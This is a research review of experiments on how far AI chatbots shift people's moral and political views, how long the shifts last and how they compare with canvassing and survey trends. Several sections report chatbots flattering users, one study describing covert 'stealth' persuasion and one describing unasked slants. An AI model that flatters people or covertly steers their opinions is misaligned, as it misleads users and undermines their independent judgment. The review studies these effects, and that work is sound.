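The 34% comes from the method that Rabb and colleagues used, which tracks individual changes instead of comparing groups. Lin and colleagues defend this method with simulations. In those where a small effect lasted, comparing the groups directly often missed it, while this method recovered the correct share.

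In these simulations, however, every change during the conversation was an effect of the chatbot. Real participants may also change their answers because they have thought about the question again. The method also counts lasting changes away from the chatbot's position. A Harris supporter who became firmer in her support after hearing the case for Trump, and stayed firmer, would raise the estimate. The 34% therefore reflects how long individual changes lasted more than how long the chatbots' effect on the difference between the two groups lasted.

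The answers about voting show how imprecise estimates of how much of an effect remains are. Immediately after the conversations, the pro-Harris chatbot had raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points compared with the pro-Trump one, and at follow-up the difference was 3.0 points. The corresponding difference for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost zero. Taken at face value, the effect on voting for Harris lasted almost completely and the effect on voting for Trump disappeared, although both came from the same conversations.

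### Do morally loaded issues move less?

Many people see some issues, such as abortion, as questions of right and wrong rather than of costs and benefits. Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that views on moralised and highly prominent issues often resist change more than views on policy questions that get little attention. If that holds for chatbots, the averages above are too high for moral attitudes.

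In late 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues had 4,829 Americans read either a short persuasive message or a neutral text (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025). Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale and support for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Messages by ordinary people did about as well, raising support by 3.4 and 2.4 points. In a third experiment, on a carbon tax, child tax credits, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration, the LLM's messages raised support by 3.2 points.

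Opinions moved most on the smoking ban and least on the weapons ban. Both bans are about protecting people from harm, so moral content alone can't explain that order. Gun control divides Americans by party, which may be why opinions about it moved less. Opinions on the weapons ban moved 1.3 points less than opinions on the four other policies, with a margin of error of about 1.4, so the difference could also be due to chance.

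Bai and colleagues also asked people how ethical the proposed bans were. Those who had read an LLM's message about smoking or weapons rated the ban 3.1 points more ethical than the control group did, a difference about as large as the effect on support. But they also rated the bans as smarter (by 2.9 points) and more compassionate (by 4.7), so the ethical rating may reflect a better overall impression of the policy rather than a separate moral conclusion.

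Newer models would probably have larger effects. In the 2025 experiments, messages written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved British readers by 6.1 and 6.9 points. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an average of 9.7 points, although this appears to be the change from before to after, without subtracting the change in a control group. In that study, telling readers that an AI had written the message made no significant difference.

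The largest policy effect in Lin and colleagues' research was on drugs, which many people see as a moral issue. They asked 501 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelics. Among the 193 without strong views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Among 99 strong opponents, arguments in favour raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group. Arguments against the measure lowered support among strong supporters by only 5.6 points.

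The change spread to some related questions but not all. In the group without strong views, people who had heard opposite sides also differed by 8.9 points on legalising drugs in general, but by only 2.6 points on cannabis, which was not significant. Many participants had probably settled their views on cannabis long before, whereas the case for legal psychedelics may have been new to them.

Attitudes towards groups of people seem harder to change than views on policy. In Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o raised warmth towards transgender people by 3.9 points, less than half its usual effect on views about British policy. But the countries, the kinds of question and the instructions to the chatbot all differed.

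In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues. This doesn't show on which issues people's views moved most, because the lead could be small either when human persuaders also did well or when nobody changed their mind.

The evidence doesn't establish that AI conversations move people's views less on moral issues than on other issues. Views do seem to move less on prominent issues where people have already taken sides, but many moral issues fit that description. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask participants how far they see each issue as a matter of right and wrong, and how much they have already thought about it.

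### Why the follow-ups don't form one decay curve

The experiments with a later follow-up give these retained shares. An asterisk means that a direct comparison at follow-up found no significant effect:

| Delay | Topic | Chatbot | Study | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | Transgender people: warmth, willingness to act, equal rights | GPT-4o | Crabtree and colleagues | 44%\*, 17%\*, 100%\* |
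| 1, 7 and 18 weeks | Legal market in kidneys | GPT-3.5 | Sheen | 62%, 33%\*, 31%\* |
| 2 weeks | Rule and outcome scores | GPT-4o | Lyu and colleagues | 59%, 74% |
| 2 weeks | Everyday wrongs | Doubao | Teng and colleagues | 63% |
| 1 month | British policy | GPT-4o | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 36% to 42% |
| Over 1 month | Harris or Trump | One arguing for each candidate | Lin and colleagues | 26%\* or 34%, depending on the method |
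| 5 to 6 weeks | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rabb and colleagues | 49% |
| 5 to 6 weeks | Views of Jews, among people who began unfavourable | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rabb and colleagues | 53%\* |
| 2 months | Participants' own conspiracy theories | GPT-4 Turbo | Costello and colleagues | About 88% |
| 4.5 months | Donations | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Not detectable |
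| 5 to 10 months | British policy | Six models | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14% |

The shares in the last column reflect the topics as well as the delays, so they don't show a single effect fading over time. The second-highest share comes from conversations about conspiracy theories, measured two months later. A person who has abandoned a conspiracy theory may rarely meet a new argument for it, while someone who has changed their mind about taxes will keep hearing the other side.

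The researchers also calculated their shares in different ways. Some compared a chatbot group with a control group, Lyu and colleagues compared people who had received opposite advice, and Rabb and colleagues tracked how each person's views changed. For the American voters, the choice of method alone changes the share from 26% to 34%.

Even the two studies of British policy don't fit a curve in which the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month. If 42% remained after one month, such a curve would leave about 0.02% (0.42 to the tenth power) after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. For 14% to remain after ten months, 82% would have to remain after the first, which is about twice what they found with GPT-4o.

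People may lose most of the change within weeks and keep the rest for much longer. Sheen followed the same people over time, and her results roughly fit this pattern, but her last two estimates are too uncertain to confirm it. The two British studies' results may also differ because the later study used newer models, which had larger immediate effects, and because many of its participants had several conversations.

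To measure how the effect fades over time, researchers would need one large experiment that randomly assigned participants to follow-ups after different delays. Each person should answer only one follow-up, because answering the same question again may remind them of the conversation and prolong its effect.

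## Do chatbots shift moral views when nobody has told them to persuade?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers told the chatbot which side to take. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to report a colleague gives no such instruction, but the reply may still favour one side. If chatbots favour the same side for most people who ask, many people's views could shift in the same direction without anyone intending it. That would happen only if people followed the chatbots' lead, and there is much less evidence about whether they do than about whether chatbots lean one way.

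### Conversations with no assigned side

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either told the model to hold one of these two positions or gave it no position at all. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead. These are the changes in people's answers compared with the control group:

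| GPT-4o's instruction | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | -0.96 |
| No position | -0.37 |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |

When GPT-4o had no position to defend, it moved people 0.37 points towards feminism, with a margin of error of about 0.27. On a 100-point scale that would be 3.7 points, less than half as far as the same model moved people on British policy when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to persuade. The effects of the two opposite instructions average 0.29 points towards feminism, close to the effect with no position. We would expect this if GPT-4o leaned towards feminism by default, strengthening the effect of one instruction and weakening the effect of the other.

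Frantzi and colleagues note other possible explanations: coherent arguments against feminism may be scarcer, and people may feel pressure to sound supportive of it. Participants answered right after the conversation, so the shift may have been brief.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) covered far more issues. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed proposals on subjects such as tax, energy, voting rules and the design of chatbots, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers told the models to act as discussion partners and gave them little other instruction. Answers to the questions on US politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but this counts movement in either direction, including movement that would have happened anyway.

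Their main test is more informative. For each of 65 proposals, they compared the average change in opinion after the chatbot conversations with the change in an earlier deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issue in small groups. Opinions tended to move the same way in both, while people who had discussed travel showed no such pattern. The conversations must therefore have moved opinions in a consistent direction on at least some proposals.

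By contrast, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss a policy issue with an LLM. When they gave the LLM no side to argue, they found no detectable movement towards its own position, and their confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had said in advance would matter. When they assigned it a side, attitudes shifted by over 10 percentage points more than when they did not.

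These findings may be compatible. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether people moved towards the position a model takes in surveys. A conversation can also teach people something that moves them in another direction, and Hewitt and colleagues' method would detect that shift. Frantzi and colleagues tested one model on one issue, and its lean on that issue may have been unusually strong.

An earlier study, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), looked at the 2024 US election when Joe Biden was still a candidate. Biden supporters and neutral voters tended to move towards Biden when a model's replies favoured him more strongly. Trump supporters tended to lose some support for Trump after replies that favoured Biden only subtly. Nobody had told the models to influence anyone. But a model's replies depend partly on what the user writes, so voters who were already warming to Biden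 may have drawn out more favourable replies.

### Help with writing, and summaries of history

People can also absorb a slant while using AI for another purpose. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant influenced the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 independent people, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers (2026)* cites similar results on a range of social issues and warns that companies may train future models on texts written this way, which could entrench the slant.

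The researchers in those experiments had added the slant deliberately. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect did not depend on false claims. A summary leaves out most facts, and the choice of what to include may be enough to favour one side.

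### Eight weeks with an AI assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. Early in the study, they had about 2,900 people discuss social media with it. They told the assistant to present social media favourably to a randomly chosen group and to weigh its benefits and harms with the others. The favourable version improved people's opinion of social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is one of the few follow-ups of a slanted conversation rather than an open attempt to persuade, and the 60% of the effect that remained is within the range for open persuasion.

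The main experiment was closer to everyday use, because participants chose their own topics. For eight weeks, the assistant looked for natural openings to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. This moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single open conversation on the same subject at the end, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations.

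One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to the platform to encourage talk about the economy. Moral controversies may come up even less often, since only 0.04% of conversations on the platform were about abortion.

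The assistant's arguments were rare, but that doesn't fully explain why they had less effect than the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive them moved by about 0.07 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The effect also didn't grow across weekly surveys. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views didn't shift any further. This is unusually direct evidence about repeated exposure, and it counts against the idea that passing remarks gradually change a person's view. It is weaker evidence about people who often ask a chatbot for moral advice, because they raise the subject themselves and get a full answer each time.

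### Inaction, generosity and the word "no"

Chatbots' default recommendations matter if people follow them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave four LLMs and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even where acting might have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their recommendation. They showed both tendencies again with everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

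The researchers traced these tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both, but the version without that training showed neither. The researchers did not test whether the models' advice changed anyone's mind.

The same models were more altruistic than people in nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. An ordinary chatbot asked about Landes and colleagues' laptop dilemma would therefore probably give generous advice, the kind that moved people less than selfish advice did.

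The preference for "no" is harder to summarise in newer models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and the labels for the answers. One measure gives a score of -1 to a model that always answers "no", whether it is asked if it approves or if it opposes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored -0.91 when it answered without a reasoning step. Most of this bias came from a preference for the word "no" itself, and the rest from a preference for the option listed last.

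OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored close to zero on that measure. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it was clearly biased toward whichever answer affirmed the question (+0.42 on a similar scale). These biases probably matter less in conversation, where a chatbot can explain its decision in its own words. When Huang had the models do that, their decisions largely matched their ratings of how acceptable each option was.

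Huang's results don't show whether the preference for inaction has also changed, because either "yes" or "no" can mean doing nothing, depending on the question. Recent models do show a related preference for keeping things as they are. Wynes, Shah and Milardović asked six chatbots about policies with a cost, such as pausing wind turbines while birds migrate. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that the chatbots favoured a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but 34% of the time when it was new. Lyu and colleagues' chatbot also made people less willing to support new policies, but the researchers had given it a rule-based morality.

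A preference for existing policy would slow moral change without generally favouring either side, because the same chatbot would tend to defend a ban where there is one and permission where there isn't. But all of these policies involved a trade-off with the climate, so the preference may be weaker on questions people see as mainly moral.

### Do different models lean the same way?

Models seem to lean in similar directions, which makes their effects less likely to cancel out across a population. In Wynes and colleagues' experiment, only 6.2% of the variation in answers came from which chatbot was replying. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how their six models changed people's views, although participants rated the conversations quite differently. They also cite *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which tested models with 2.49 million writing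 requests on 212 political issues, as evidence that models' biases are highly correlated. In Huang's experiment, most models ranked the moral dilemmas similarly, though Gemini 3 Flash was an exception.

Aldahoul and colleagues came closest to comparing agreement among models with agreement among people. They put 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans to 41 LLMs. Across all models and issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models therefore cluster on the liberal side, while American voters' views span the whole range. Chatbot training seems to be responsible, as with the preference for inaction, because three models were near the political centre before this training and close to strong Democrats after it.

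The liberal lean is weaker in real conversations. The researchers took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. A panel of three LLMs judged 64% to 80% of each model's replies neutral. Every model gave more replies judged liberal than conservative. The gap was 7 percentage points of all replies for Grok 4.1 Fast, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24 for Mistral Large 3. The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

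### Does flattery cancel the lean?

Chatbots also tend to praise users and confirm what they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. If a chatbot confirmed everyone's view, it could make people more certain without moving the average much. Suppose 60 of 100 people rate the acceptability of assisted dying at 70 out of 100, and the other 40 rate it at 30. If chatbots push everyone 2 points further towards the side they already favour, the average rises from 54 to 54.4. In a yes-or-no survey, 60% would still call it acceptable.

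In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, opinions were slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations than before, but the increase was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans did not change, whereas the deliberative polls had narrowed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may challenge people less than fellow citizens with opposing views do.

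People seem more likely to change their opinion when a chatbot disagrees with them. In an experiment with 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots (2026)* reports that 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for a chatbot that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios (2025)*, which examined 336 people's conversations with persuasive chatbots, suggests that people with extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees.

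Frantzi and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that flattery leaves average opinion unchanged. When GPT-4o had no position to defend, they classed 98% of its conversations as sycophantic, yet opinion still moved towards feminism. People who started out more sceptical of feminism moved further towards it, the opposite of what we would expect if the model had simply confirmed their views. The comparison with the control group makes regression to the mean an unlikely explanation.

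This is possible because the paper's definition of sycophancy covers the manner of a reply as well as its content. A chatbot can praise a user's insight and then offer facts that point the other way. Users who were flattered felt that the chatbot agreed with them more, but the paper found no difference in how much their opinions changed. That last result is imprecise because fewer than one in ten conversations lacked flattery. Its margin of error is about half a point, which is larger than the entire shift towards feminism.

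Flattery may matter more in ordinary use than in a ten-minute experiment. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a review, argues that models increasingly mirror a user's language and framing as their shared history grows. A single update can also suddenly change how much a model flatters users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

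### Net direction, issue by issue

A model's overall political lean can hide large differences between issues. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models were to the left of strong Democrats on health care, climate and welfare, but between the two parties on gun control, immigration and taxes. Of the eight models they examined closely, Claude was the most conservative on abortion, while Mistral Large was liberal on abortion but strongly conservative on policing. On issues like these, the net direction of any shift in users' views would depend on which models they use.

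| Issue | How chatbots lean | Shift in people's views without instructions to persuade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism | Supportive, judging by GPT-4o's effect | 0.37 points out of 10 towards feminism |
| Tax, energy, voting rules and chatbot design | Similar effects across six models | Tended to follow the direction of deliberative polls |
| US policy in general | More liberal than the median voter on most issues | None detected |
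| Abortion | Differs between models | Unknown |
| Self-interest or the good of a group | More altruistic than people | Unknown |
| Acting or doing nothing in a moral dilemma | Towards doing nothing, in models from 2024 | Unknown |

Only the first row gives both the direction and size of a shift in something close to a moral attitude, and that result comes from a model OpenAI has since retired. For most moral questions, we can only guess the direction from how models answer surveys, and Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment shows that people don't necessarily shift toward a model's views.

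On some issues, chatbots' known leanings point in opposite directions. A chatbot with liberal positions would probably support legal assisted dying, while one that prefers existing policy would support it where it is already legal and advise against legalising it elsewhere. The net direction of influence could therefore differ between countries even if everyone used the same model.

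## How do these shifts compare with ordinary moral change?

Whether a shift of a few points is large depends on how much people's moral views change without a chatbot. Political scientists have sent canvassers to people's homes and surveyed the residents months later. Philosophers have checked what students buy for lunch after an ethics class, and survey organisations have asked Americans the same moral questions for decades.

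### Ten minutes on the doorstep

*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) studied a campaign in Miami in which 56 canvassers talked with voters about transgender people for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to see transgender people's experience in that light. A control group talked about recycling. Of the 501 people who came to the door, those who talked about transgender people became about 10 points warmer towards them on a 100-point scale, and were still more accepting three months later. In Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o raised warmth towards transgender people by less than half as much.

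Later canvassing experiments found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three of them, with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the two on transgender people, canvassing was at most half as effective as in the Miami campaign, perhaps because the organisations had less practice.

The third was about unauthorised immigrants and had the longest follow-up. These are the effects compared with a control group, as Cohen's d:

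| | From 4 days | 1 month | About 4.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for inclusive policies | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Reduction in prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The last figure for prejudice was the only one that narrowly missed statistical significance. The canvassing took place just before the 2018 midterm elections, when Donald Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants, so the effects lasted even though voters were hearing the opposite message.

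About 73% of the policy effect measured in the first survey remained after four and a half months (0.08 / 0.11). That looks much higher than the share that lasted in most chatbot studies, but the first survey began four days after the conversation, when some of the effect may already have faded. The share depends on when the effect is first measured. The kidney-market chatbot's effect after 18 weeks was 31% of its immediate effect but 50% of its effect after a week.

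The canvassing figures are also conservative, partly because they include people who came to the door and then refused to talk. Among those who began the conversation about immigrants, the average effect over the three surveys is 0.12 instead of 0.08. An AI dialogue on the same subject also reduced prejudice by 0.12, but the researchers measured that right after the conversation. The canvassing researchers also presented their surveys as unrelated to the visit, so voters had little reason to give answers that would please the canvasser.

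Kalla and Broockman also tested a shorter conversation about immigrants, with the same arguments but without the personal stories. It had no detectable effect (d = 0.02). Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the opposite with chatbots, where facts worked better than a strategy modelled on this kind of canvassing. This may be partly because a chatbot can make dozens of points in five minutes, while a canvasser can make only a few. The subjects differed too, and stories may matter more for feelings about a group than for views on housing or tax.

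### The influence that fades in three days

Teng and colleagues suggest that AI may influence people for longer than other people do. They contrast their two-week result with *Conformity to the opinions of other people lasts for no more than 3 days* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014), which found that conformity in ratings of facial attractiveness fades within about three days.

Chinese college students rated 280 photographs of young women on an 8-point scale. After each rating they saw a number, supposedly the average rating of 200 other students, which was usually one to three points above or below their own. They rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, these numbers still affected ratings after one and three days, but there was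 no evidence of an effect after seven days or three months.

Nobody in this experiment gave any reasons. Students could have shown an effect a week later only if they had retained some trace of one number among 280. Teng's participants talked about each of four scenes for five minutes, which would probably have left a stronger memory whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person. The canvassing experiments, in which the effects lasted for months, are a better guide to human influence. A direct test would have people discuss the same scenes with either a person or a chatbot.

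### An ethics class and what students bought for lunch

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) studied 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels in favour of vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms.

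About a week later, 43% of them agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups (d = 0.35). This effect is somewhat larger than the kidney-market chatbot's after a week.

The researchers also obtained campus receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The drop showed no sign of fading over several weeks. But students' opinions predicted their purchases only weakly (a correlation of -0.13), so the change in opinion may not explain the change in purchases.

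The study was not properly randomised. Students did not know in advance which groups would discuss meat, but the researchers could not fully control who joined which group. The teaching assistants chose their topic, and all those who taught the meat sessions were vegetarians. Among their students, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the assistant, so the teacher may have mattered as much as the arguments. A separate test with meal vouchers found no difference in what the two groups bought, although only a third of students used them. The later paper *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* is more reassuring. It extended the research to another 730 students and notes that a different team had also found a drop in meat purchases.

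Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because they expected students' opinions about it to be unstable. Results can differ with another topic. The charity groups' essay argued that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it to people in poverty, yet afterwards those students had weaker intentions to avoid luxury spending than the meat groups did (d = 0.25).

### How often do adults change their minds for good?

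Repeated surveys of the same people show how much views change in ordinary life. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. It compared two explanations for why people's answers change. In the first, people update their views, and any later change starts from the new view. In the second, people have a settled position, and their answers vary around it for temporary reasons.

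The two accounts make different predictions about the third answer. If people update, their second answer should predict it better than their first. If their views are settled, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey's model measures this with a number, φ:

Expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistent people's answers are. A φ of 0.5 means the two earlier answers are equally informative, as they would be if views were settled. A φ closer to 1 means more of the changes last.

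Interviewers asked 2,259 people on three occasions whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been varying around a settled view, about half of them, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This probably understates it, because the 129 would also include some people who had changed their minds. The total would also be 147 if 37 people, still only 1.6% of the sample, had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated the new answer by chance.

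Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 40% of the questions. On most questions, their method detected lasting change in less than 1% of people, and on no question did it detect lasting change in more than 5%. On some questions, including whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, the evidence of lasting change disappeared for people over 30.

These results make it less surprising that much of a chatbot's effect fades, since people seem to return to a settled view after many other influences too. But if everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, this would not be measured as updating, because the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would be unaffected. A chatbot could therefore slightly change a whole population's average opinion without the change appearing in φ.

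### Same-sex marriage, 1996 to 2026

The rise in support for same-sex marriage is one of the fastest well-measured changes in American moral opinion. Gallup found that 27% of adults supported legal recognition in 1996 and 71% in 2022, an average rise of 1.7 percentage points a year. Support had fallen to 65% by May 2026. A more direct measure of moral attitudes is the share of adults who consider same-sex relations morally acceptable. Fortune (2026) reports that this share was about 40% in 2001 and rose by nearly 30 points over the next two decades, or just under 1.5 points a year. It is now 62%.

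Support for same-sex marriage rose unevenly. In Gallup's poll-by-poll figures (2023), it was 42% in 2004 and 40% in 2009, then rose by an average of 3 points a year to 55% in 2014. Gallup also changed its wording in the mid-2000s. When it tested both versions in May 2006, support was 39% with the old wording, "marriages between homosexuals", and 42% with the new one. That gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, about 3 points of the 44-point rise came from the change in wording.

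The order of questions may matter even more. In May 2004, Gallup asked about gay rights and relations before asking about same-sex marriage, and 42% supported it. In March and July of that year, when Gallup did not ask those questions first, support was 33% and 32% (Gallup, 2025). This gap of 9 or 10 points is about as large as six years of average change, or as the immediate effect of a persuasive chatbot on British policy views. Answers can evidently move that far without many people changing their minds.

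Some of the long rise came from younger people replacing older ones. In 2021, Gallup found 84% support among adults under 35 and 60% among those aged 55 or over. If 1.5% of adults die each year and people turning 18 take their places, replacement would raise support by about 0.4 points a year if the gap between the two groups is 24 points, or 0.6 if it is 40. On these assumptions, replacement would account for between a fifth and about a third of the average rise.

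The rest must have come mostly from people changing their minds. In 2021, 60% of people aged 55 or over supported same-sex marriage. They had all been at least 30 in 1996, when only 27% of all adults supported it, and deaths among the oldest can't plausibly explain the rise. Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting change within individuals on all six of their questions about gay rights. They point to the shift among political leaders during those years, including President Obama's support for same-sex marriage. Views on legalising marijuana also changed a great deal, but they found that this happened mainly through generational replacement.

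### Putting the yardsticks together

In table rows with a Cohen's d, the percentage points are the number of people in a hundred who would change sides if opinion had started evenly split and answers followed a bell curve. The canvassing figures cover people who began the conversation. An asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant.

| Yardstick | When measured | Cohen's d | Percentage points |
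| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canvassing about transgender people, Miami | Average from 3 days to 3 months | 0.22 | 9 |
| Canvassing about transgender people, later experiments | Average of 1 week and 1 month | 0.10 at the door, 0.08 by phone | 4 and 3 |
| Canvassing about immigrants | Average from 4 days to 4.5 months | 0.12 | 5 |
| Ethics class on factory-farmed meat | About 1 week | 0.35 | 14 |
| AI dialogue about immigrants | Right after | 0.12 | 5 |
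| Chatbot on a legal market in kidneys | 1 week and 18 weeks | 0.26 and 0.13\* | 10 and 5\* |
| AI on British policy | 5 to 10 months | About 0.08 | 3 |
| Conformity about faces | 7 days | None detected | Not comparable |
| Lasting change in adults' views | Over 2 years | Not comparable | Under 1% of people on most questions, in either direction |
| Support for same-sex marriage | 1996 to 2022 | Not comparable | 1.7 a year |

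The d of about 0.08 for British policy comes from dividing the remaining 1.9 points by an assumed standard deviation of 25 points. If that assumption is right, the effect of an AI conversation after most of a year was about as large as the effect of a canvasser's phone call within a month. But the British participants had signed up for online studies and often had several conversations, while the canvassers contacted voters unannounced.

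The last two rows measure something different from the experiments. Kiley and Vaisey count everyone who changed, in either direction. The figure for same-sex marriage is a net change across the country, while an experiment measures a difference among people who had the conversation.

Broockman and Kalla point out that the 10-point gain in Miami was larger than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. But the national rise was an average over everyone. If canvassers had achieved the same 10 points with one American in a hundred, the national average would have risen by 0.1 points.

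## Could shifts of this size move the average judgment of a population?

As with canvassing, the effect of chatbots on average opinion depends on how many people they reach. On the assumptions below, AI conversations would move a population's average view on one issue by between 0.1 and 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. The range is wide mainly because it is not known whether a second conversation adds to the effect of the first or only renews it.

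### From one conversation to an average

A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

Population shift = share exposed × net direction × immediate effect × retained share

The share exposed is the proportion of people who have discussed the issue with a chatbot. For the last two numbers we can use the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found an immediate effect of 12.9 points on British policy views and 14% of it left after a median of ten months. The first two are only illustrative, because nobody has good figures for them on a moral issue. Suppose that 30% of people are exposed and that the net direction is 0.2, so that chatbots push 60 of every 100 users one way and 40 the other. If each of these users had one conversation ten months ago, the average has moved by:

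0.30 × 0.2 × 12.9 × 0.14 = 0.11 points

The confidence interval on the retained effect stretches this from about 0.02 to 0.2 points, which no ordinary opinion poll could detect.

People who use chatbots regularly may return to the same issue. Suppose they do so every month, always hear the same side, and each conversation only restores the original effect. Suppose also that about 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the one-month follow-up with GPT-4o. Just before each new conversation, the population's average judgment would then still be 0.30 × 0.2 × 12.9 × 0.40 = 0.31 points from where it started.

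If the effects add up instead, a person's total shift is the sum of what remains from every past conversation. For the retained share to fall exponentially from 40% after one month to 14% after ten, it has to lose about 11% of its value each month. The sum is then 0.40 + 0.36 + 0.32 and so on, which approaches 3.63. The population shift would reach 2.1 points after a year and level off at 2.8:

| Conversations | Shift in each person pushed | Population shift, net direction 0.2 | Population shift, all pushed the same way |
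| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, ten months ago | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Monthly, each renewing the effect | 5.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Monthly, with diminishing effects | 24 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Monthly, adding up in full | 47 | 2.8 | 14 |

The last row can't be realistic for long, because it requires someone who started at 50 to end up at 97, and people who started higher would reach the end of the scale. The row above it accounts for this limit by assuming that everyone starts at 50 and that each conversation closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the chatbot's side. The first conversation closes 12.9 of the 50 points, or about a quarter, and later ones produce smaller shifts because less distance remains.

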